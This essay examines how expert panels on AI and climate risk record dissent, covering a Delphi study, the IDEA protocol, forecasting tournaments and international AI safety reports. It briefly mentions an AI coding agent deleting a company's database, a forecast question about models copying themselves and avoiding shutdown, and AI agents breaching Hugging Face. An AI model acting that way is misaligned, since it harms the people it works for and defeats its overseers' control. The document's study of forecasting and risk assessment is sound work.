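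Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) describes the next plenary, in October 2025, as lengthy, difficult and not always fruitful. The IPCC reports that governments agreed on a workplan for 2026 only. None of these decisions changed the rules on differing views. Scientists who disagree with the new report on physical climate science had their first formal chance to object from 10 August to 2 October 2026, when the IPCC (2026) opened the draft to expert review. Under the current rules, their comments and the authors' replies should become public once the report is finished.

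## What multi-round studies of AI risk reveal about dissent

Research on AI risk has no archive of drafts and objections like the IPCC's. The closest thing is probably the supplement that Saeri and colleagues published with their three-round Delphi study in June 2026. It contains more than a hundred excerpts from panellists' written comments. Some panellists say a colleague's argument changed their mind, and others explain why they think everyone else is wrong.

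### The panel and what it saw

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants by emailing people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asking experts to nominate colleagues, approaching professional contacts, and posting a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. They couldn't track a response rate for the other two.

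Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at the companies building the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. If so, sceptics were underrepresented before the first round, because an expert who thinks AI risk is mostly hype has little reason to spend three months rating it.

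Except on a question about their top concerns, panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This restriction keeps out uninformed guesses, but also informed outsiders. An economist who thinks security experts exaggerate the cost of cyberattacks could not have said so in a rating.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's answers, the comments themselves, and AI-written summaries of the comments. In the summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals, they read that worried experts expected substantial to severe harm, and that some experts thought AI had no goals of its own. One panellist wrote a long reply to this second view, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through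 its checklist is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters. Delphi's inventors hoped for this kind of exchange, in which a view reaches someone who disagrees and that person answers it. But panellists also learned the majority view from the same summary, where they read that "skepticism dominates" about whether modest safety measures would help.

In later rounds, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. This probably helps dissenters keep their answers, since changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it, but it helps people who misread the question keep theirs just as much. It also makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because the expert may have weighed every comment and kept their view, or may have moved on without reconsidering.

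Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how far the ratings moved between rounds, or whether the 58 who left had answered differently from those who stayed. Saeri and colleagues have posted their data, so anyone could work out both if the files keep the rounds separate. The published results don't show whether the panel converged at all, which is a strange gap given that the researchers describe Delphi as a way of building consensus.

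### Ten opponents inside a consensus

Panellists rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, and how responsible those groups were for addressing it, on scales from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) They call this rule conservative. Here is what it does to two imaginary panels of 100 people:

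| Answers | Within one point of the median | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 give 5, 29 give 4, ten give 1 | 90% | 61% | Yes |
| 22 give 5, 55 give 4, 23 give 3 | 100% | 55% | No |

The first panel meets the criterion for consensus even though ten people are at the opposite end of the scale from the majority. The second panel fails even though nobody is more than one point from the median, but it would pass under the supplement's version of the criterion. A panel of 163 raters could reach consensus with as many as 16 holding the opposite view, and a panel of 34 could do so with as many as three.

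One real panellist's dissent illustrates what those ten might be thinking. Most of the panel gave governments and regulators a high share of responsibility for most risks. This expert rated them "minimally responsible" for dealing with AI-enabled fraud and said the others were making a category error, like holding judges responsible for crimes. On this view, a regulator's job is to make somebody else address the risk. The argument affects what the majority's ratings mean, although it contains no new evidence about fraud. A reader who sees only a mark for consensus would not learn of the argument.

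Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. The median can be 5 on a five-point scale only if at least half the panel answered 5, so those pairs are already most of the way to meeting the second condition. A median of 3 doesn't require any such agreement. If 49 people answer 1, two answer 3 and 49 answer 5, the median is 3, and the chart would show "moderately vulnerable", a view that only two people hold. The real panels were presumably much less divided. The first condition, however, is easier to meet when the median is 3, because three of the five answers lie within a point of 3 and only two lie within a point of 5. So some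 of the pattern is probably real, but the medians in the middle are still the best place to start looking for dissent in these results.

### What an average chance of catastrophe hides

Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, and set no consensus threshold for severity. That was a good decision because experts could express a small chance of catastrophe without having to pick one level or agree with each other.

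The headline figures, however, are means of the experts' answers. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or help design weapons) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues say that, on severity, the experts disagreed most about these probabilities of catastrophe.

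How great? They give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the first figure. It's easy to mistake this for the range of expert opinion, but it describes only the uncertainty in the mean. We can use it to get a rough idea of the spread, though. Such an interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 9.5 / 3.92, or about 2.42 points. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities gave ratings, the standard deviation was

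2.42 × √120 ≈ 26.5 percentage points.

With 95 raters, the standard deviation would be about 24. Either way, it is larger than the mean of 21.5%, and since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered well below the mean and some far above it. A panel in which 72% of people said 5% and 28% said 64% would have the same mean and spread, though the actual answers were surely more varied. Still, it is quite possible that most experts put the probability of catastrophe below 10% for some of the 18 risks whose average is above 10%.

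The public versions of the study make this harder to see. The first takeaway in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, is that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", with no mention of the spread. But the paper explains in a footnote that these are panel means and that 10% is only a reference level. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, labels one set of bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although no expert chose a category. A reader could easily conclude that a fifth of the panel predicted disaster and the rest ruled it out.

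Some of the disagreement was also about the scale's broad definition of a catastrophe, which included financial losses above $100 billion. One panellist argued that cyberattacks using AI were already catastrophic because they cost more than $20 billion a year, a threshold the panellist apparently got by dividing $100 billion by five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe under this definition, even in a future that goes well for nearly everyone.

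Repeated rounds are supposed to clear up this sort of misunderstanding, but these comments come from the second and third rounds, so it persisted through at least one exchange of views. The second panellist's complaint is useful dissent even though it contains no prediction about AI, because anyone who takes it seriously will read the whole table of probabilities differently.

### Did the method limit conformity?

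Saeri and colleagues support their claim that Delphi reduces conformity by citing a set of guidelines on running Delphi surveys. Their own study can't test this claim because it had no control group without feedback.

The panellists' comments are mildly encouraging. They plainly paid attention to the group, and several mention the median or the "consensus view". Those who moved towards it often said why. One raised their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to networks of interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's comments, and explained how tutoring and grading systems might leak student records or repeat one another's mistakes. This panellist seems to have learned from the others. Another moved away from the group, raising several ratings because the others seemed to underestimate how quickly people come to trust a system that is nearly always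 right. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

The supplement can't show how common each reaction was, because Saeri and colleagues chose excerpts partly for being representative, in that several experts had made a similar point. This rule is sensible for summarising a panel, but it makes informative dissent harder to find. If only one panellist had known about an unpublished safety test, her colleagues could have read her comment between rounds, but the public would have been unlikely to see it.

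The paper lists 188 authors, many of whom were panellists. Their ratings were anonymous, but their names are on a conclusion that calls for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay". A panellist who gave every risk a 1% chance of catastrophe could have declined to sign, or signed anyway for the credit. The paper has no minority statement where someone who signed could have recorded their disagreement.

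### Facts, values and definitions

Saeri and colleagues sort the remaining disagreement into two types. They consider disputes about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They see disputes about responsibility as largely normative, because people's values affect, for example, how much blame they think a company deserves for supplying computing power that someone else misuses.

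More Delphi studies should distinguish disputes about forecasts from moral disputes. A government can commission research on the forecasts, but research won't settle the moral disputes. Averaging also makes less sense for moral views, because their mean doesn't estimate anything the way a mean of forecasts does.

Saeri and colleagues treat responsibility as a question of values, but they defined it as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is mainly about values. They then asked for a single rating covering all three. One panellist complained that the consensus on AI-generated misinformation "misunderstands the technical ability of developers of general-purpose AI" to prevent it. The panellist argued that a company can limit access when it runs a product but has much less control when it builds the underlying model. This is a factual claim, and if it's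 right, a government would want to hear it. A reader who regards responsibility as a matter of values would skip over it.

The official definition of vulnerability covered both exposure to a risk and the harm that would follow. One panellist nevertheless disagreed with the majority that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that users suffer the harm but attackers target developers and the companies running the systems. Asking about exposure and harm separately might quickly resolve this disagreement, whereas more evidence about attacks would not.

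Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about responsibility as a whole. They had a fair reason not to split the question, since the questionnaire was already very long, but as a result nobody can tell from the ratings which disagreements are about facts.

### The IDEA protocol

Other researchers use the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which keeps the repeated rounds but does not seek consensus. Experts first study the question alone and give private estimates with their reasons. They then discuss their differences and make a second private estimate, and analysts combine the results by formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe IDEA as a modified Delphi in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

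These steps don't require agreement, so a dissenter can't hold up the process and has less reason to give in. The discussion does bring back the kind of meeting that Delphi's inventors distrusted, but an expert who loses an argument there, or is too polite to start one, can still give her own estimate afterward.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. They modelled nine kinds of attack and asked a human panel about one of them, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part.

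Experts had to answer as many as 50 questions, covering each of the model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The factors included the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. The researchers defined each level of ability by the hardest task an AI system could solve from a set of hacking problems. For each question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds.

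Breaking the risk into factors helps reveal dissent, because two experts can agree on the total for incompatible reasons. If one thinks AI will double the number of attackers and another thinks it will double their success rate, both predict twice the damage. If they were asked only about damage, their answers would match, even though they would probably want different defences.

The way Murray and colleagues combine the answers also protects minority views. Suppose eight of the nine experts think AI will change nothing, while the ninth thinks it will triple both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, making the damage nine times as great. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give (8 × 1 + 3) / 9 ≈ 1.22 for both factors and 1.22 × 1.22 ≈ 1.49 for the damage, a rise of about half that none of the nine predicted.

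Murray and colleagues instead run a simulation many times, each time using only the answers of one randomly chosen expert. In this example, eight-ninths of the runs would show no change and one-ninth would show a ninefold rise. The ninth expert might be wrong, but readers can see from the full set of results that someone expects a drastic change.

In the real results, the mean of the human experts' total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A reader who sees only the mean would miss this.

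### Confident outliers

Murray and colleagues also looked at whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each answer, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between her best guess and the group's mean. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert, which is 1 if her ranges are always wider when her best guesses are further from the group's mean, and around 0 if there is no such pattern. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

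They suggest that we should expect a rational person among equals to have a high score. If eight colleagues with the same information reach a different answer from yours, you've probably made a mistake, and your range should be wider. A low score may then mean that someone is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

Murray and colleagues recognise that the words "with the same information" matter here. The expert with the unpublished safety test knows why she differs from her colleagues, so she has no reason to widen her range, and keeping it narrow would lower her score. Someone who misread the question and never noticed would look the same. An organiser who gave less weight to experts with low scores would therefore discount her informed dissent along with the other person's mistake.

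Two odd responses from the panel show how hard it is to tell mistakes from dissent. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the figure, which seems likely, but someone who thought AI would help defenders more than attackers might also give a lower estimate. Another expert gave the same answer for one factor at all five levels of AI ability. This person may have been careless, or may have believed that solving practice problems is very weak evidence of ability to carry out real attacks, which would be a serious objection to the whole model. Only the experts' written reasons, which the protocol calls for, could settle either case.

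Because expert time is scarce, Murray and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a substitute for the human panel, having it play five security experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues say this might be genuine agreement or might just mean that five personas are less diverse than nine people. The second explanation seems much more likely, because one model wrote all the answers.

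For the other eight kinds of attack, simulated experts supplied all the estimates of AI's effect, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. That check can't add the unusual view a tenth human expert might have brought.

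## Forecasters who argued about AI risk and did not converge

Some groups of experts argue for months and hardly converge. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, and most of the rest specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. They spent about four months debating what might wipe out humanity, with cash prizes for the best arguments. That was plenty of time for discussion to wear down minority views, if it reliably does so.

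### Four rounds and a prize for persuasion

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Participants first wrote down their forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. Finally, every team read the other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants explained their forecasts at each stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

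As in a Delphi study, participants answered in rounds and read one another's reasons. But the organisers set no threshold for agreement and didn't require anyone to sign a joint text.

The payments also didn't penalise dissent. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash. The organisers set aside more money to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do the same for extinction by 2100, because a small payment at the end of the century would motivate hardly anyone to think harder today. Instead, they asked for each person's own belief without a reward, and separately paid people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. A dissenter could therefore earn money by predicting the majority view without pretending to share it.

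### How far the two groups moved

The organisers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause it by 2100:

| | First private forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

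The experts' median halved, which closed about half of the gap in percentage points. The ratio between the groups shrank much less. The experts still put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 33, and the other group put it at about 1 in 260. A government that multiplies probabilities by lives lost should care about the gap in percentage points, but the ratio seems a better guide to whether the two groups had come to see the problem the same way.

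Both medians fell. If the superforecasters had been learning from the experts or deferring to them, their median should have risen. Only the experts' drop could be a sign that one group persuaded the other, and it has other explanations. Karger notes that the drop is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are independent, but he puts little weight on it, partly because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured people.

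Drop-out is another possible cause. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed, though he thinks the final figures would have been similar if everyone had stayed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the results, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

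The experts did not give high estimates for every kind of disaster. Both they and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Both groups had records of asteroid impacts to work from and apparently used them in much the same way. On nuclear war, where the record is thinner, the specialists' median was 0.5% and the superforecasters' was 0.07%.

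It's also unclear how firmly anyone held these numbers. The institute put the AI question to several hundred members of the public, whose median was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some known rare events, and their median fell to 1 in 30 million. That is a 600,000-fold drop after seeing a short list, whereas the experts' estimate halved over four months of argument. In later tests, several people picked the lowest probability on whatever list they saw, so the second answer isn't obviously better than the first. When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't yet tried this on experts or superforecasters.

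### Why the arguments did so little

Karger read the debates as they happened. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would cite an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence, and neither would have any reason to change their forecast. On other questions, someone would point out a fact that a colleague had forgotten, and the colleague would change her forecast.

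Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves that had come to nothing, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a participant who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and he began to think the problem might be solvable.

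McCluskey had found a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. He suspected the same man had several more cruxes that he never described. There wasn't time to find them, with dozens of other topics to cover.

The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after the much stronger GPT-4 came out, the institute followed up with a few participants, who mostly kept their forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period. The participants may have already allowed for such progress, or they may have become attached to forecasts they had spent four months defending in writing.

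### Looking for cruxes on purpose

Critics could still say that the participants had never engaged properly with AI. Josh Rosenberg, Karger's colleague, therefore led a follow-up on AI alone, published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median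 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasters estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4. That is a sensible reason to worry less, but it is unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

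The participants also proposed short-term cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. To see how the institute measured their value, take its example of a concerned forecaster who starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen. If it does, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her average estimate afterwards is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

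The average of her possible later estimates has to be 25%, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower her estimate now. But she does expect her estimate to move up or down, by about 7.5 percentage points on average. A question is a better crux the more a person expects its answer to move their estimate.

A crux that is useful to one person may still do little to bring two people closer to agreement. The concerned forecaster can't expect her own view to move towards the sceptics', so by her own reckoning the gap will close only if the sceptics are surprised by what they learn. The sceptics can reason the same way about her.

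One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. This tenfold increase would close less than one percentage point of the gap. If nobody found such abilities, the concerned group would worry somewhat less. The institute expected this crux to reduce the difference between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

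The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. AI agents' breach of Hugging Face in 2026 looks like one, though it doesn't show that those agents could also copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

Other cruxes may matter more than the participants predicted. They considered each one separately, so nobody knows how they would react if ten resolved in the same direction, and people often misjudge how they will respond to news. Even so, it is striking that the two sides chose dozens of questions and found so little that could bring them together.

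### A disagreement about timing and about the world

The groups were much closer on some long-run questions than their headline forecasts suggest.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
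| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The third row includes outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the world's population or a collapse in human well-being, so some of the agreement comes from the broader question. Timing explains much of the rest. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take several more centuries to displace humans. They also doubted that killing everyone would be easy and were more confident that society would respond in time.

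These forecasts reflected differences that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought had a poor predictive record. Benchmark results due by 2030 are unlikely to settle these differences.

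Although the two sides' forecasts were far apart, at 0.12% and 20%, several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. The two sides may therefore find it easier to agree on what to do than on the probability.

### What the stalemate says about conformity

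These results count against the idea that discussion always suppresses dissent. Forecasters who put the risk at 0.1% and forecasters who put it at 25% read one another's arguments for weeks, and nearly all of them kept their positions. Either they felt little pressure to conform or they resisted it.

However, these forecasters had others on their side. In the follow-up project, each sceptic had ten allies and eleven opponents. Among the mental health experts described earlier, only large majorities drew opinion further towards the group, so we would least expect anyone to give way when the two camps are equal. Neither project therefore shows what would happen to one dissenter facing nine opponents.

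People may also have conformed within their own camps. The tournament's teams spent a whole stage with members of their own group before they met the other group, and a group's median can stay the same while its outlying members move towards it. The follow-up offers some support for this, since a highly informative crux for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this was probably informational influence, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that she has learned something. That is reasonable, but it means that each side was looking to its peers for a reason to change its mind, even though the opposing arguments came from the other group.

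The same evidence gives less support to the idea that experts learn from one another. Participants in the follow-up could summarise the other side's case well, but their views barely changed. Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who answered a question about changed beliefs reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

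Karger and colleagues suspect that the tournament's participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they couldn't be embarrassed by the right answer about 2100. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These proponents also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. That mistake makes them look a little less like the expert with the unpublished safety test, who would know that she was in a minority. But the sceptics couldn't be embarrassed either, so the explanation should apply to them as well.

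People who work on AI risk have probably heard the standard objections many times, so hearing them again would have given them no new evidence. If so, they were right not to change their forecasts. This is harder to say of the superforecasters who were hearing the arguments for the first time.

### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

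| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better every time, but the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would lead a reader who had trusted both groups equally to favour the experts on AI progress by about 65 to 1, which is far too much because it treats the results as independent.

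The experts were also surprised. Actual progress fell at the fastest end of both groups' forecasts, and the most accurate forecasters had expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. The minority view was therefore informative on this subject. A panel that had to agree in 2022 on one sentence about mathematics would almost certainly have left out a gold medal by 2025.

Outside AI, the specialists' optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists who generally expect fast progress in their own fields would succeed in AI and fail in climate technology, as these did, even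 without special insight into either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median is therefore a good default, but it did worst on AI, where the other forecasters could have learned from the dissenters.

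### Why this doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe

The tournament gives little support to the idea that people who were right about the Olympiad are probably right about extinction. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. An analyst who weighted participants by their scores, as in Cooke's method, would therefore have no clear reason to expect a higher or lower estimate of extinction risk.

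That comparison mixes AI questions with questions about hydrogen and bioweapons, so it could hide a link between accuracy on AI questions and concern about AI. But Karger says that the participants most and least concerned about risk made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If both groups predicted much the same thing for 2025, that year's results are little help in judging which group is right.

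Capabilities are also only one step in the argument. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can substitute for human labour in all kinds of work, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%. A superforecaster could admit that she had badly underestimated AI progress and remain much less worried than the experts. To share their level of concern, she would also have to change her mind about whether such systems would try to kill people, whether they could, and whether anyone would stop them.

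Surviving AI until 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, since the superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of only about 1.03. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identified this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began, noting that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

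More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now tracks experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts from the same people are especially useful for studying dissent. Someone whose forecast was far above the median before one surprisingly fast advance may have been lucky, or may expect rapid progress in everything. If she is also right when progress is slower than her colleagues expected, she probably knows something they don't, and the organisers can ask her about it before the next round.

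## How international AI assessments record disagreement

Forecasters in the tournament could keep their own numbers, however far apart they were. Experts who assess AI for governments have to agree on wording instead, and three international projects show what happens to their disagreements. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Singapore Consensus, a document on research priorities, grew out of a conference on AI safety.

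| | Who decides the text | What counts as agreement | Where a dissenter can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair, under the 2024 rules | Consensus among government-nominated advisers, but the Chair can proceed without it | A footnote or appendix |
| UN panel | The 40 members | "Broad consensus", with no stated threshold | No stated place |
| Singapore Consensus | The organisers, after rounds of comments | "Broad consensus", with no stated threshold | No stated place |

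### The right to a footnote

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first editions of Bengio's report. Reports should state clearly where experts agree, and acknowledge where and why they disagree. The Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the content, including the wording. A panel of advisers nominated by governments comments on the drafts.

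If the advisers disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This procedure has an advantage over the IPCC's. A delegate who objects to a sentence in an IPCC summary can delay its approval, which gives everyone else a reason to pressure her to drop the objection. Bengio's advisers have no such power, so nobody needs them to drop their objections. As Chair, he can overrule them, but they can still tell readers that they disagree.

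Only the advisers have this right. In 2024 they included professors and officials from bodies such as the US Department of Commerce. The rules gave no such right to the researchers who wrote the chapters or to the senior scientists who advised them. If the expert with the unpublished safety test had been one of the writers, she could have argued with Bengio about the text, but she would have had no right to a footnote if she lost.

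Bengio barred private-sector representatives from contributing to the interim report that preceded the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. He did this to avoid conflicts of interest, though he invited companies to submit evidence for the full edition. The reason was respectable, but companies run many of the tests, so the exclusion kept out some of the people most likely to have evidence nobody else had seen. By 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were reviewing drafts. The IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them, but the rules for this report don't require anyone to do so.

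### One dissenter among 32 advisers

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), from May 2024, has a section near the end called "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the adviser from Ireland. In the first, he objects that the tone is too negative. The report does say that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he worries that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone does, and that this would weaken its effect on policymakers.

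In his second entry, he said he wanted later editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a particular finding. None of the 32 advisers recorded a view that a risk was more or less probable than the text implied, or that the evidence for it was weak. Yet the report's conclusion says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". So almost none of their substantive disagreement appears in the section for differing views.

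The advisers may simply have felt that the main text already covered their views, since a sentence like "some experts think X, while others think Y" gives neither side much to object to. But an adviser who objects has to put her name and her country's name to the objection. According to the list of advisers in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the panel will also "share and promote the findings" in members' own countries, which is awkward for a member who has publicly objected to the report.

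Readers cannot always tell how many people a single dissenting entry represents. Seoighe described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), so his objections may have come from several people or from him alone.

Recording his view did not settle the question of scope. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as the UN panel's.

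### Fewer traces after 2024

The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions have no section for differing views, so readers can no longer look in one place to find out whether any advisers dissented. Advisers may still have disagreed, and some may have recorded their dissent in footnotes, which the rules also allow.

It isn't clear whether the advisers still had the right to record a dissent in 2026. The 2024 dispute rules cover only the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and call for a review before any further editions. In July 2025, the accompanying UK government web page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still included a promise that dissenting views could appear in the report. Its change log records a new list of advisers but no new rules.

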